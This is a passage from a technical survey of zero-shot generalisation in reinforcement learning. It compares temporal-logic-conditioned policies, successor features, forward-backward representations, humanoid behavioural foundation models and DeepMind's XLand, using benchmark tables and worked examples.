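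GCRL-LTL's average success rate on the robot arm was 0.55 ± 0.27, and the intervals for the ten individual formulas ranged from ±0.19 to ±0.33. If the ten scores had varied independently, averaging them would have reduced the interval to about ±0.09. It hardly shrank, so the policies from different training runs must have ranged from good at nearly every formula to bad at nearly every formula.

The interval shows how much the result might change with new training runs, but not with a different choice of formulas. Jackermeier and colleagues acknowledge that some of their results may depend on the tasks they picked.

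### Are longer formulas harder than they should be?

JAXOLOTL does not report a separate success rate for training tasks, so readers cannot calculate a generalisation gap from its scores. SpecRLBench compares performance on formulas from the training distribution with performance on formulas outside it. Formulas in the first group require the agent to reach two or three goals (2.6 on average), and those in the second require five. Both groups use the same propositions and operators, so the comparison mainly tests length generalisation.

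An agent has more chances to fail on a longer task, as in Oh and colleagues' Minecraft lists. If it completes the shorter formulas with probability p and is just as reliable at each goal in the longer ones, it should complete the longer ones with probability roughly p^(5/2.6). The table applies this estimate to the ZoneEnv results. RAD-embeddings, which JAXOLOTL does not include, gives the policy a pretrained encoding of the automaton.

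| Method | Shorter formulas | Longer formulas, expected | Longer formulas, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenZ-LTL | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| DeepLTL | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| RAD-embeddings | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| LTL2Action | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.04 |

In ZoneEnv, formula length alone accounts for the losses of GenZ-LTL and DeepLTL, and the same calculation fits their results in LetterWorld and on the arm to within about two percentage points. GCRL-LTL did worse than expected from length alone in ZoneEnv but not in the other two environments. RAD-embeddings and LTL2Action fell further than expected in all three, and LTL2Action completed almost none of the longer formulas.

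Guo and colleagues attribute the drops to new automaton structures and longer sequences that the policies had not learned to represent. That explanation fits RAD-embeddings and LTL2Action, which encode the whole automaton or formula. But DeepLTL seems to have reached individual goals about as reliably in the longer sequences as in the short ones.

### Where the methods reach 90%

The table shows JAXOLOTL's success rates on finite tasks, with 95% confidence intervals. GenZ-LTL appears twice because its usual version relies on a hand-designed reduction of the observations.

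| Method | LetterWorld | ZoneEnv | Robot arm | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenZ-LTL, reduced observations | 0.99 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | – |
| GenZ-LTL, full observations | 0.93 ± 0.00 | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 0.45 ± 0.22 | 0.84 ± 0.12 |
| StructLTL | 0.90 ± 0.01 | 0.95 ± 0.01 | 0.94 ± 0.00 | 0.96 ± 0.01 |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.94 ± 0.00 | 0.93 ± 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.27 | – |
| DeepLTL | 0.87 ± 0.01 | 0.92 ± 0.02 | 0.51 ± 0.17 | 0.80 ± 0.09 |
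| SemLTL | 0.79 ± 0.01 | 0.83 ± 0.02 | 0.51 ± 0.05 | 0.83 ± 0.04 |
| LTL2Action | 0.42 ± 0.03 | 0.43 ± 0.03 | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 0.34 ± 0.09 |

In LetterWorld and ZoneEnv, several methods reach 0.9. On the robot arm, only StructLTL and the reduced version of GenZ-LTL do, and in Warehouse only StructLTL does. The intervals on the arm are too wide to rank GCRL-LTL, DeepLTL, SemLTL and the full-observation version of GenZ-LTL. A study that used only ZoneEnv would not have shown most of these differences.

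In LetterWorld, LTL2Action never succeeded in more than 2% of attempts on the three formulas that contain the operator G ("always"), which helps explain its low average. Its success rates on the other seven ranged from 27% to 90%, with the highest on visiting eight letters in order, the longest sequence in the suite. Jackermeier and colleagues describe its training formulas as sequences of goals to reach, with or without things to avoid until then. Such formulas can be written without G, so the network may never have seen the operator in training. DeepLTL also did worse on these three formulas than on most others, but it still succeeded in 53% to 79% of attempts, since the automaton had already turned "always" into a list of things to avoid.

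Endless tasks expose other weaknesses. In Warehouse, SemLTL succeeded in 83% of finite tasks but averaged only 0.2 rounds on the patrol tasks, compared with 3.1 for StructLTL. In ZoneEnv, GCRL-LTL completed 5.7 patrol rounds, more than StructLTL's 3.7, but it scored only 30 on the tasks that require staying in a zone, compared with 573 for StructLTL. GCRL-LTL is trained only to reach places, which probably explains why it does well at patrolling but poorly at staying.

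### A choice that depends on the last subgoal

A myopic policy pursues its current subgoal without regard to later ones. This rarely causes failure in ordinary navigation tasks, because an agent that takes a poor route can usually still finish. Abate and colleagues designed a grid world where a poor route can make the task impossible. The agent must collect a parcel and then either a hammer or a wrench, depending on the task. Two one-way conveyor belts lead to two rooms, each of which contains a parcel but only one of the tools. An agent that considers only the parcel may therefore take the belt to the wrong room and be unable to return.

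A policy that receives one subgoal at a time gets "reach the parcel" in both tasks. Suppose it then enters the hammer room with probability q. Since the two tools are equally likely, its success rate is at most

½q + ½(1 − q) = ½

More training cannot raise this limit, because the input lacks the information needed to choose. SemLTL solved the task, but its success rate dropped to 50% as well when Abate and colleagues removed the numbers that describe which propositions will matter later.

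Jackermeier and colleagues extended the test to sequences of k subgoals. The first k − 1 subgoals lie in order along both belts, and only the last determines which belt is correct. For every k above 1, GenZ-LTL and GCRL-LTL scored 50%. GCRL-LTL plans the whole sequence but passes only the first subgoal to its policy, so the plan cannot influence how the agent reaches that subgoal. The methods that give the policy the full task generally kept high success rates up to k = 32. Each value of k has only two formulas, so the test measures foresight more than the ability to handle new specifications.

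The longer sequences became much harder when the agent also had to find the belts and search the rooms. All the non-myopic methods then did worse as k increased. Some training runs reached 100%, some settled on always entering the same room, and others never learned to earn reward. An average of 50% could therefore mean that every policy was myopic, or that half the policies always succeeded and the rest always failed.

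ZoneEnv-NM is a more realistic test of foresight. Entering a purple zone removes all the green zones for the rest of the episode, a side effect that appears in no formula. For the task "visit purple, green, yellow and red in any order", the agent has to visit green before purple, even if a purple zone is closer.

| Method | What the policy receives | Success rate in ZoneEnv-NM |
|---|---|---|
| StructLTL | Remaining sequence of subgoals | 92.7% |
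| DeepLTL | Remaining sequence of subgoals | 83.6% |
| GenZ-LTL | Current subgoal | 70.0% |
| SemLTL | Description of the remaining task | 67.5% |
| GCRL-LTL | Current proposition | 66.9% |
| LTL2Action | Remaining formula | 44.2% |

SemLTL did no better than the two myopic methods, although its policy receives information about the later parts of the task and had used it on the conveyor belts. Jackermeier and colleagues conclude that a policy given the full task may still ignore the later parts, because it has to learn to use them. SemLTL's score of 83% in the standard ZoneEnv suggests that some of its failures here have other causes. GenZ-LTL succeeds almost every time in the standard version, so most of its failures here probably come from entering purple zones too early.

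### Adding more propositions

To test how the methods cope with a larger vocabulary, Jackermeier and colleagues trained them on the robot arm with increasing numbers of colours. The test formulas always used the same eight colours, so the tasks did not become harder. All the methods except the reduced version of GenZ-LTL got worse as colours were added. By 11 colours, GCRL-LTL and the full-observation version of GenZ-LTL had lost most of their success. StructLTL was the best of the general methods up to nine colours and then declined sharply.

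There are two possible reasons. One is the number of possible tasks, since the number of possible subgoals, counted as in the previous section, grows from 1,024 for eight colours to 11,264 for eleven. The other is grounding, because the policy must learn which of its many readings belongs to which colour. Jackermeier and colleagues consider grounding the main cause, and GCRL-LTL's results support this view. GCRL-LTL failed even though its policy receives only a single colour name and so had just three more inputs to learn.

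The reduced version of GenZ-LTL avoids this problem because its hand-written program does the grounding. The policy receives only one thing to reach and a list of things to avoid, sorted by distance. It never receives the colours, so it has nothing new to learn when an eleventh colour is added.

On the arm, this engineering raises GenZ-LTL's success rate from 0.45 to 1.00. But it requires observations that can be separated by proposition, so it can't be used in Warehouse. It also doesn't help on the conveyor belts, where the agent observes only its own position. None of the methods in JAXOLOTL combines foresight, a large vocabulary and independence from hand-designed observations.

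### Symbols that never occurred in training

Even the reduced version of GenZ-LTL requires advance knowledge of what kinds of proposition can occur. Guo and colleagues say that researchers have barely studied adaptation to entirely new propositions. Jacques Cloete and colleagues introduced PlatoLTL in 2026 to generalise across the symbols in LTL formulas. According to Jackermeier and colleagues, it does this with parameterised predicates.

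A parameterised predicate is a statement with a blank to fill in, such as "the robot is within x metres of the sink". If a policy has been trained with x = 1 and x = 3, it only needs to interpolate to handle the new proposition x = 2. The approach should therefore work best for propositions that vary along a scale or share describable features. JAXOLOTL does not include PlatoLTL, so it offers no direct comparison between PlatoLTL and the other six methods.

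### Learning which propositions are true

Both benchmarks supply a perfect labelling function. In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (February 2026), Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues train a network, called the grounder, to do the labelling from images. It outputs a probability for each proposition, and the most likely proposition is used to update the formula. The rest of the system closely follows LTL2Action.

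Nobody tells the grounder which proposition is true in an image. It has only the formula, the images from an episode and the rewards, which follow the same rule as in LTL2Action. The researchers therefore convert each formula into an automaton that can be in several states at once, each with some probability:

q_t = Σ_j p_t[j] · q_{t−1} T_j

Here p_t[j] is the grounder's probability for proposition j at step t, T_j contains the transitions that j causes, and q_t is the resulting distribution over the automaton's states. The automaton predicts a reward from q_t, and training corrects the grounder using the error between the predicted and actual rewards.

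A single task may leave the meaning of the symbols ambiguous. If a robot is rewarded for reaching either the sink or the cupboard, the grounder could swap the two symbols without error. A second task that rewards only reaching the sink rules this out. Sharing one grounder across 10,000 training formulas gives it many such clues.

The table compares learned labels with perfect labels and with Kuo and colleagues' method, the only earlier multi-task method that did not use a labelling function. Scores are average total rewards, with a maximum of 1. The grid is a Minecraft-like world, and the plane contains coloured circles.

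| World and task | Learned labels | Perfect labels | Kuo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, sequences, as in training | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.951 |
| Grid, sequences, longer | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.430 |
| Grid, avoidance, as in training | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.031 |
| Grid, avoidance, longer | 0.767 | 0.745 | −0.016 |
| Plane, sequences, as in training | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.903 |
| Plane, sequences, more in parallel | 0.930 | 0.983 | 0.138 |
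| Plane, avoidance, as in training | −0.008 | 0.002 | −0.012 |

Learning the labels barely reduced performance in the grid, where the grounder became accurate within the first 5% of training. In the plane, the grounder exceeded 95% accuracy but was less reliable at detecting whether the agent had fully entered a circle, which may explain why performance dropped from 0.983 to 0.930. The policies failed completely at avoidance in the plane even with perfect labels, so label errors did not cause that failure.

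The simulator still needs true labels to calculate rewards during training, but the agent does not need them afterwards. The test is also fairly easy, since exactly one proposition is true at each step and every proposition refers to the agent's location. Pannacci and colleagues name noisy observations and symbols that do not depend on location as the next steps.

### Several agents with rules for coordination

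A formula can also describe what several robots should do together. SpecRLBench tests this by putting policies trained with a single robot into a shared ZoneEnv and ignoring collisions. A central program finds the shortest path through the automaton and gives each robot its part. GenZ-LTL succeeded in 80% of attempts when the robots had separate tasks and 69% when they had shared ones, compared with 63% and 51% for DeepLTL. Because the robots cannot communicate, this setup cannot handle some formulas, such as those that require one robot to wait until another has finished.

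ACC-MARL, which Beyazit Yalcinkaya and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a policy for cooperative tasks by giving it an encoding of each agent's automaton. It can handle unseen tasks, but Guo, Işık and colleagues (2026), in *SpecMAGIC*, point out that it is limited to tasks that end and that belong to individual agents. Their own system, released in October, accepts endless tasks and explicit rules for coordination. They add four operators to LTL:

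- α Req β: β must happen before α happens for the first time.
- α EachReq β: β must happen before each separate occurrence of α.
- Sync[I, α, m]: at least m of the agents in group I satisfy α at the same moment.
- Async[I, α, m]: at least m of the agents in group I satisfy α at some point, not necessarily together.

These operators are shorthand for ordinary LTL formulas. For example, under the formal definition, α Req β is the same as ¬α U β. If α means "robot 1 is in the kitchen" and β means "robot 2 has mopped the floor", robot 1 has to stay out until robot 2 has mopped. Negating Sync sets an upper limit, such as at most one robot at the sink at a time.

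The obvious way to plan for such a team is to combine all the automata into one, but each robot multiplies the number of states. The carpet task from the previous section has a four-state automaton, so ten robots with tasks of that size would produce 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations before adding any rules for coordination.

SpecMAGIC avoids building the combined automaton. It first lists the sequences of reach-avoid subgoals that would satisfy each robot's task and each coordination rule. It then builds a tree of partial plans. At each step, it picks a partial plan at random, advances some of the tasks or rules by one subgoal, and keeps the result if the subgoals are compatible. For example, it rejects a step that requires robot 1 to enter the kitchen while a rule still forbids it. The search ends when every sequence is complete. Guo and colleagues prove that any plan it finds satisfies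 the specification and that, if such a plan exists, it will almost certainly find one given enough samples. The plan need not be the fastest, because the planner has no information about how the robots move.

Each robot then carries out its subgoals with its own policy, which can be trained with methods such as DeepLTL or GenZ-LTL. In navigation tasks with unseen specifications, SpecMAGIC substantially outperformed existing approaches and still performed well as the number of robots grew. As with GenZ-LTL, most of the generalisation comes from a hand-written program, which in SpecMAGIC also handles the coordination rules.

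## Tasks given as reward functions

A temporal-logic formula is either satisfied or not, but many tasks are a matter of degree. A robot may need to walk as fast as it can while keeping its arms still. A reward function can express this by giving every state a number. In the branch of research called zero-shot reinforcement learning, the reward function is the task specification.

In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) divide the problem into two phases. The agent first learns from transitions without rewards, each recording a state, an action and the next state. It is then given a reward function and must immediately produce a good policy for it using only elementary computations. The environment stays the same, so only the task specification is new. Practical methods exploit the relationships between tasks, although one could in principle list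 every possible reward function to some precision and learn the best policy for each in advance.

### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, describe each state by a short list of numbers, its features φ(s), and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(s) = φ(s)·z

The vector z lists the weights and so specifies the task. Suppose an agent takes action a in state s, follows a policy π from then on, and passes through the states s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. Its expected return is

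Q(s, a) = E[φ(s₁)·z + γφ(s₂)·z + γ²φ(s₃)·z + …]

Since z is the same in every term, it can move outside the expectation:

Q(s, a) = E[φ(s₁) + γφ(s₂) + γ²φ(s₃) + …]·z = ψ(s, a)·z

The vector ψ(s, a) contains the successor features, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature the agent will encounter. They depend on the environment and the policy but not on the reward, so an agent can learn them before it has a task.

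For example, suppose a household robot has two features. The first is 1 when it is holding a cup, and the second is 1 when it is at the sink. If a policy keeps the robot standing at the sink with empty hands and γ = 0.9, the policy's successor features there are (0, 10), because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If a new task gives a reward of 3 for every step at the sink, then z = (0, 3), and the robot can calculate without any new experience that the policy's value there is 30.

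When the reward comes as a function or a set of examples, the agent finds z by least-squares regression, which minimises the average squared difference between r(s) and φ(s)·z:

z = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[φr]

The averages run over states in the data.

### A four-state example

The robot's two features distinguish four kinds of state. Suppose all four are equally common in the data. Then

E[φφᵀ] = [[1/2, 1/4], [1/4, 1/2]]

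The table gives two tasks. The first rewards holding a cup, and the second rewards holding a cup at the sink.

| State | Features | Reward, task 1 | Predicted | Reward, task 2 | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup, elsewhere | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| No cup, at the sink | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Cup, at the sink | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| No cup, elsewhere | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

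For the first task, E[φr] = (1/2, 1/4) and the regression gives z = (1, 0), which reproduces the reward exactly. For the second, E[φr] = (1/4, 1/4) and z = (1/3, 1/3). No weighted sum of the two features can be 1 when both are present and 0 when only one is, so the regression gives some reward to states that should earn none.

The predicted rewards still rank the states sensibly, but maximising them can produce the wrong behaviour. Suppose the robot is at the sink and needs five steps to reach a cup and five more to carry it back. With γ = 0.9, staying at the sink has a predicted value of 3.33. Fetching the cup earns nothing for the first five steps, 1/3 per step on the way back and 2/3 per step from then on, for a discounted total of 3.13. A robot that maximises the predicted rewards therefore stays at the sink forever and earns none of the true reward.

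Adding a third feature for "holding a cup at the sink" and setting z = (0, 0, 1) would fix this. But the designers would have to anticipate the combination, whereas a temporal-logic formula can join any two propositions with "and".

The choice of features matters more than their number. Touati and colleagues describe a ring of n places where the agent can step left or right. Giving each place its own feature takes n features, but the sine and cosine of the agent's angle around the ring are enough to produce the best policy for reaching any place. In a two-dimensional maze, the agent's coordinates x and y specify its position exactly but do not work as features, because a reward of the form ax + by can only pull the agent in one direction and cannot single out a spot in the middle.

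### Reusing old policies

Knowing how well an old policy would do on a new task does not yet give the agent a good policy for it. Barreto and colleagues' solution is generalised policy improvement. The agent stores the successor features ψ₁, …, ψₙ of n policies, each learned for a different task. On a new task z, it estimates the value of every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest estimate:

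π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a)·z

The agent repeats the comparison at every step, so it can follow one stored policy for a while and then another. Barreto and colleagues prove that, if the value estimates are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy from every state. It is strictly better if no single stored policy is best everywhere. If the estimates are wrong by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ).

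A second theorem limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible policy for the new task:

shortfall ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × minⱼ‖z − zⱼ‖ + ε)

Here φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector, and minⱼ‖z − zⱼ‖ is the distance from the new task to the nearest task the agent has already solved. This makes precise the idea that an agent should do well on a task similar to one it has solved.

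In one experiment, a simulated two-joint arm trained on four target positions, and its performance also improved on eight targets it never trained on. The features were the negated distances to all twelve targets, so the designers had already supplied the quantity each test task rewarded. The second theorem doesn't explain this improvement. Each task was specified by a vector with a single 1, so the distance between any two tasks is √2. The theorem's limit on the shortfall is therefore at least 2.8φ_max/(1 − γ), which is more than the largest shortfall possible in this environment.

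The comparison takes longer with each stored policy. Borsa and colleagues avoided this by training one network ψ(s, a, z) for a family of policies, where the policy for task z picks the action with the highest ψ(s, a, z)·z. During training, the agent draws random vectors z and treats φ(s)·z as its reward. If training is perfect, the network gives an optimal policy for every reward that is an exact weighted sum of the features.

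### Forward-backward representations

Successor features do not specify how to choose φ. In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) learn the features along with the policies. They start from the successor measure M, which gives the discounted time a policy will spend in each part of the state space after a given state and action. Multiplying this time by the reward in each part and summing the results gives the policy's value for any reward function.

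A full table of M would be enormous, so Touati and Ollivier approximate it with two networks. The forward network F(s, a, z) represents where the policy for task z will go from here, and the backward network B(s′) represents how a state can be reached. For states s′ drawn from the training data, whose distribution is ρ, training aims for

M(s, a, ds′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) ρ(ds′)

Inserting this into the value of the policy gives

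Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z)·E[B(s′)r(s′)]

The agent therefore sets z = E[B(s′)r(s′)], which makes its value F(s, a, z)·z, and always takes the action that maximises this value. A policy that always picks the best action according to its own true value function is optimal, so if the approximation is exact, the method gives an optimal policy for every bounded reward function.

Setting z = B(g) sends the agent to state g. Task vectors can also be added and subtracted, so B(g₀) + B(g₁) sends the agent to the nearer of two goals, and subtracting a multiple of B(g₂) makes it avoid a third state. Touati and Ollivier tried such combinations in mazes, on a robot arm and in *Ms. Pac-Man*. The agent reached its goals, but they tested these combined tasks only through individual examples. An agent trained only to reach single goals could not take on such a task after training.

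The policy is guaranteed to be optimal for every reward only if the representation is exact, which it is not in practical systems. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that an exact representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are combinations of state and action. With continuous movement, that number is infinite, whereas experiments typically use 50 or 100 dimensions. With too few dimensions, the estimated values for some rewards are wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. Touati and colleagues accept that with d dimensions the policies are exactly optimal only for a d-dimensional family of rewards, the same limit that successor features have. Learned features still have the problem shown in the four-state example, but for rewards that the network represents poorly.

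Touati and Ollivier give a guarantee for approximate representations. If the approximation error averages at most ε and rewards never exceed 1 in size, the return is within 3ε/(1 − γ) of the best possible. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the guarantee allows a shortfall of 3 when no policy can earn more than 10. They expect small representations to preserve broad patterns in the reward and blur the details. In a grid maze, an agent using a 25-dimensional representation often stopped right next to its goal.

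Training is also difficult because F and the policies depend on each other. Zheng and colleagues show that the usual proof of convergence fails for this reason, though training may still converge. In a world with three states and three actions, FB had not reached an exact solution after 100,000 training steps. Their simpler variant, one-step FB, learns the successor measure only of the behaviour that produced the data, then improves on that behaviour once. It converged in the small world and had higher average scores than FB in eight of ten benchmark domains, although several of the differences were small. One round of improvement may not be enough when the best policy is very different from the behaviour in the data.

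### The first systematic test

Touati and colleagues compared forward-backward representations with ten ways of choosing successor features. They tested the agents on 13 kinds of task in four simulated environments. The agents had to reach places in a maze, or make a two-legged walker, a cheetah or a four-legged robot do things such as stand, run, jump or flip. They trained on existing data that exploration programs had collected without any task, and received a reward function only after training.

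The baseline was TD3, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, trained separately for each task on the same data with the rewards included. Forward-backward representations reached 81% of TD3's score on average, and 85% on the best of the three datasets. The runner-up, which used features from the graph of state transitions, reached 74%. Most of the other choices gave inconsistent results.

These scores were good for 2022, but they are weak evidence about performance on "any reward function". Four of the tasks for each robot were variations on standing and moving. On the four-legged robot, even features from an untrained random network did well, so some of those tasks did not require good features. The data also came from programs designed to explore widely.

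### Small and narrow datasets

Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, tested less suitable data. In one maze, they removed all leftward actions from the data. The remaining actions were enough to reach both goals, but the forward-backward agent reached neither. It had no data on moving left and overestimated the value of doing so.

Their remedy is to lower the estimated value of actions that are absent from the data, for all tasks at once. On datasets of only 100,000 transitions, the best version scored about 1.5 times as high as the original method. It also scored 20% higher than a comparable algorithm trained separately on each task, which is surprising because that algorithm had access to the rewards during training. With full datasets, the change made little difference.

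On data collected by agents pursuing a single task, the original method reached only 10% of the task-specific algorithm's score, and the corrected version reached about 68%. Data quality mattered more than either correction, because an agent cannot learn what is missing from its data, whatever the reward function. With full datasets, the original method averaged 389 points on data from wide exploration and 111 on data from random actions.

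### Humanoid control

Researchers now often call these systems behavioural foundation models, by analogy with large language models that people can prompt for many tasks. According to *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025), the term first described a system for quickly imitating demonstrations, and the survey extends it to any foundation model for controlling behaviour. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it more narrowly, for a model that gives near-optimal policies for any reward function with little or no extra computation.

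The best-documented example is Meta Motivo, which Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) present in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*. It controls a simulated human body with 69 action dimensions. Random exploration would mostly produce falls, so Tirinzoni and colleagues also trained it on about 29 hours of recorded human movement, without rewards or task labels. A second network learns to distinguish the recordings from the agent's behaviour, and training encourages the agent to move in ways that this network cannot distinguish from the recordings.

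The test used 45 reward functions for movements involving different body parts, speeds and heights. Meta Motivo averaged 61% of TD3's score, where TD3 trained from scratch on each reward. A larger version, with 288 million parameters instead of 25 million, reached 72%. A planning method with access to the true simulator scored about 18% more than the smaller version, but took at least 30 minutes for an episode that Meta Motivo completed in 12 seconds.

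The return may understate how well Meta Motivo did. Fifty people watched clips of Meta Motivo and TD3 performing the same tasks, and judged that the two succeeded about equally often. They found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 in 4%. A reward for moving forward does not specify how to hold the arms, and TD3 used this freedom to score higher. Meta Motivo learned how people move from the recorded movements.

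The recordings also limit what the model can do. It struggles with movements on the ground, which are rare in the recordings. It also cannot handle objects or navigate, because it senses only its own body. A reward for crawling is easy to write, but, like "open the jar", it requires movements that the agent has hardly practised.

*BFM-Zero* (2025) applies a similar method to a physical humanoid, the Unitree G1. One policy accepts movements to copy, poses to reach and reward functions without retraining. *OMG* (2026), which presents a competing approach, describes both models as close to low-level execution and adds a separate system that turns commands such as speech into movements.

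### Results from 2026

Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* that much of the loss comes from calculating z. Least squares gives every state in the data equal weight, so if only a few states earn a high reward, the regression can fit the many others well and get those few wrong. Their method, BLS, starts from the least-squares answer and adjusts z to widen the gap between the predicted rewards of high-reward and low-reward states. The networks stay frozen, and the adjustment takes about a second.

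The table gives average success rates on OGBench, a benchmark of simulated navigation and object manipulation. HILP learns a representation that arranges states by how many steps apart they are, while TD-JEPA learns one by predicting the features of future states.

| Representation | Least squares, state input | BLS, state input | Least squares, image input | BLS, image input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
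| Forward-backward | 40.8% | 44.8% | 37.5% | 39.1% |
| TD-JEPA | 32.6% | 45.3% | 35.7% | 39.8% |
| HILP | 31.1% | 39.1% | 33.4% | 39.4% |

Success rates varied widely between tasks. With state input and BLS, the forward-backward agent reached its goal in 88.8% of attempts in a medium-sized maze, but no representation exceeded 26% on moving two cubes or 16% on a puzzle with nine buttons. BLS also improved results on 42 of the 45 humanoid tasks, though generally by less than on tasks with rare rewards. With HILP, BLS slightly outscored a policy trained directly to reach goals, which averaged 37.7%. That policy is given the goal and does not have to infer it from rewards.

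BLS would not help in the four-state example, because the adjustment also favours two equal weights there, and multiplying z by a constant does not change the best policy. Better inference can recover only information that the features contain.

Scores from different teams are again hard to compare. On OGBench's single-cube tasks, Zheng and colleagues measured 2% for the forward-backward method and 30% for HILP, while Tu and colleagues measured 50.4% and 84.5% for the same two methods with ordinary least squares. Zheng and colleagues had reimplemented all the methods because earlier papers reported inconsistent results. Findings also differ on whether using images lowers performance. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that performance on walking and similar tasks drops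 sharply when agents receive images instead of exact states, which they attribute to the networks attending to irrelevant parts of the picture. The OGBench averages show no such general drop.

Learning features through successor measures may not be worth the trouble. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) obtains competitive results with features trained using only next-state feature prediction and a regularisation term that stops the features from all becoming alike. *ABI* (2026) drops the task-conditioned policy and uses its learned representation to choose among actions that other frozen policies propose.

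### Do reward labels make the test few-shot?

In most of these tests, the agent receives a sample of states, each labelled with its reward, rather than a formula for the reward function, and calculates z from that sample. Touati and colleagues used 10,000 labelled states for every environment except the maze, where they gave the agent the goal directly. They call the method "truly zero-shot" if the reward comes as an explicit function, and "few-shot, zero-planning" if it comes as samples.

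Both can reasonably be called zero-shot, because the networks stay frozen and the agent makes no attempt at the task before scoring begins. If the reward function is a program, the system can run it to label states it has already stored with rewards, which takes about seven of Meta Motivo's twelve seconds. These labels add no information to the specification, so calculating them is a way of reading it, much as the methods in the previous sections translate a formula into an automaton.

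The case against calling this zero-shot is strongest when no program can compute the reward. If a person has to judge whether a robot has folded a towel neatly, someone must label thousands of states before the robot can start. If the agent can observe rewards only by acting, it has to explore again to collect them, as Touati and Ollivier acknowledge. Those episodes are practice on the new task, even if no weights change. A task given as a language command requires neither labelled states nor further exploration.

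The sample can also miss the task altogether. If one state in 10,000 earns a reward and the rest earn nothing, a random sample of 10,000 states has a probability of about 0.37 of containing no rewarded state:

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

The calculation then gives z = 0, and the agent has no information about what to do. If a program computes the reward, the system can use it to label more states, whereas a person would have to keep labelling them by hand.

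Labelling stored states with a known reward function is zero-shot under the definition used for the other kinds of specification, but collecting rewards by acting in the environment is not. Practice on the new task does not always improve results. Tu and colleagues compared their method with two that adjust z during 20 rewarded episodes of each new task. Averaged over five representations, those two methods succeeded in 20.8% and 27.7% of attempts, compared with 28.7% for plain least squares and 35.1% for BLS, neither of which used practice episodes.

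In either case, the policy itself may encounter little that is new. During training, it receives vectors z drawn at random from the space that later contains the test tasks, and Jeen and colleagues describe it as near-optimal provided that the new z lies within that training distribution. As with the reach-avoid subgoals of GenZ-LTL, a fixed calculation turns an unfamiliar specification into a familiar kind of input. The network still has to generalise, because it trains on only a sample of an infinite set of vectors, but it never has to process the reward function itself.

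## XLand and its held-out games

XLand is a 3D simulation from DeepMind. Its task specifications are logical formulas that also serve as reward functions, because the agent earns a reward of 1 at each step when its formula is true. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues trained agents on about 700,000 XLand games and tested them on games that never occurred in training.

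An XLand task consists of a world, a game and co-players. The world sets the terrain and the starting positions of objects and players. The game gives each of two or three players a goal. The co-players are the policies that control every player except the agent being tested. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes. Each player sees the world in first person and carries a gadget that can freeze an object for five seconds or remove an object or player for three seconds.

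### Goals made of relations

A goal combines simple relations: two things are near each other, one can see the other, a player holds an object, or something is on a floor of a certain colour. With nine kinds of object, five floor colours and the two players "me" and "opponent", there are 212 relations, and a goal can require each one to be true or false. Relations joined by "and" form an option, and options joined by "or" form the goal. For example, a player might have to hold a purple sphere near a yellow sphere, or else be near the yellow sphere and see an opponent who is not holding it:

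(hold(me, purple sphere) ∧ near(me, yellow sphere)) ∨ (near(me, yellow sphere) ∧ see(me, opponent) ∧ ¬hold(opponent, yellow sphere))

The agent receives this goal at every step as a matrix, along with its camera image. In the matrix, 1 means a relation must be true, −1 means it must be false, and 0 means it doesn't matter.

| | hold(me, purple sphere) | near(me, yellow sphere) | see(me, opponent) | hold(opponent, yellow sphere) |
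|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Option 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Unlike LTL formulas, these have no operators for time. A goal describes a state of the world, and the agent has to work out how to reach and then maintain that state. The agent never receives the other players' goals or its own rewards.

The network encodes each relation by its name and by the colour and shape of the things it connects, so "hold the purple sphere" shares most of its description with "hold the yellow sphere". A module called GOAT (goal attention) estimates the return for the whole goal and for each option, and lets the agent act as if the most promising option were its only goal. In one test episode, the agent had picked up a black pyramid and was looking for a way to an orange floor when a yellow sphere came into view. The agent's estimate for the option "pyramid near yellow sphere" rose sharply,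 and it took the pyramid to the sphere instead.

During training, the simulator supplies the true value of each relation in the goal, and the network learns to predict these values from its observations. At test time the agent has no labelling function, so it has to recognise for itself whether, for example, a sphere is near a pyramid. Grounding is therefore a larger part of the problem than in the temporal-logic benchmarks.

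### Selecting tasks of the right difficulty

Many randomly generated tasks teach an agent nothing, because it either succeeds already or has no chance. Before using a task for training, Stooke and colleagues' system therefore runs ten episodes with the agent and ten with a policy that acts at random. It accepts the task only if
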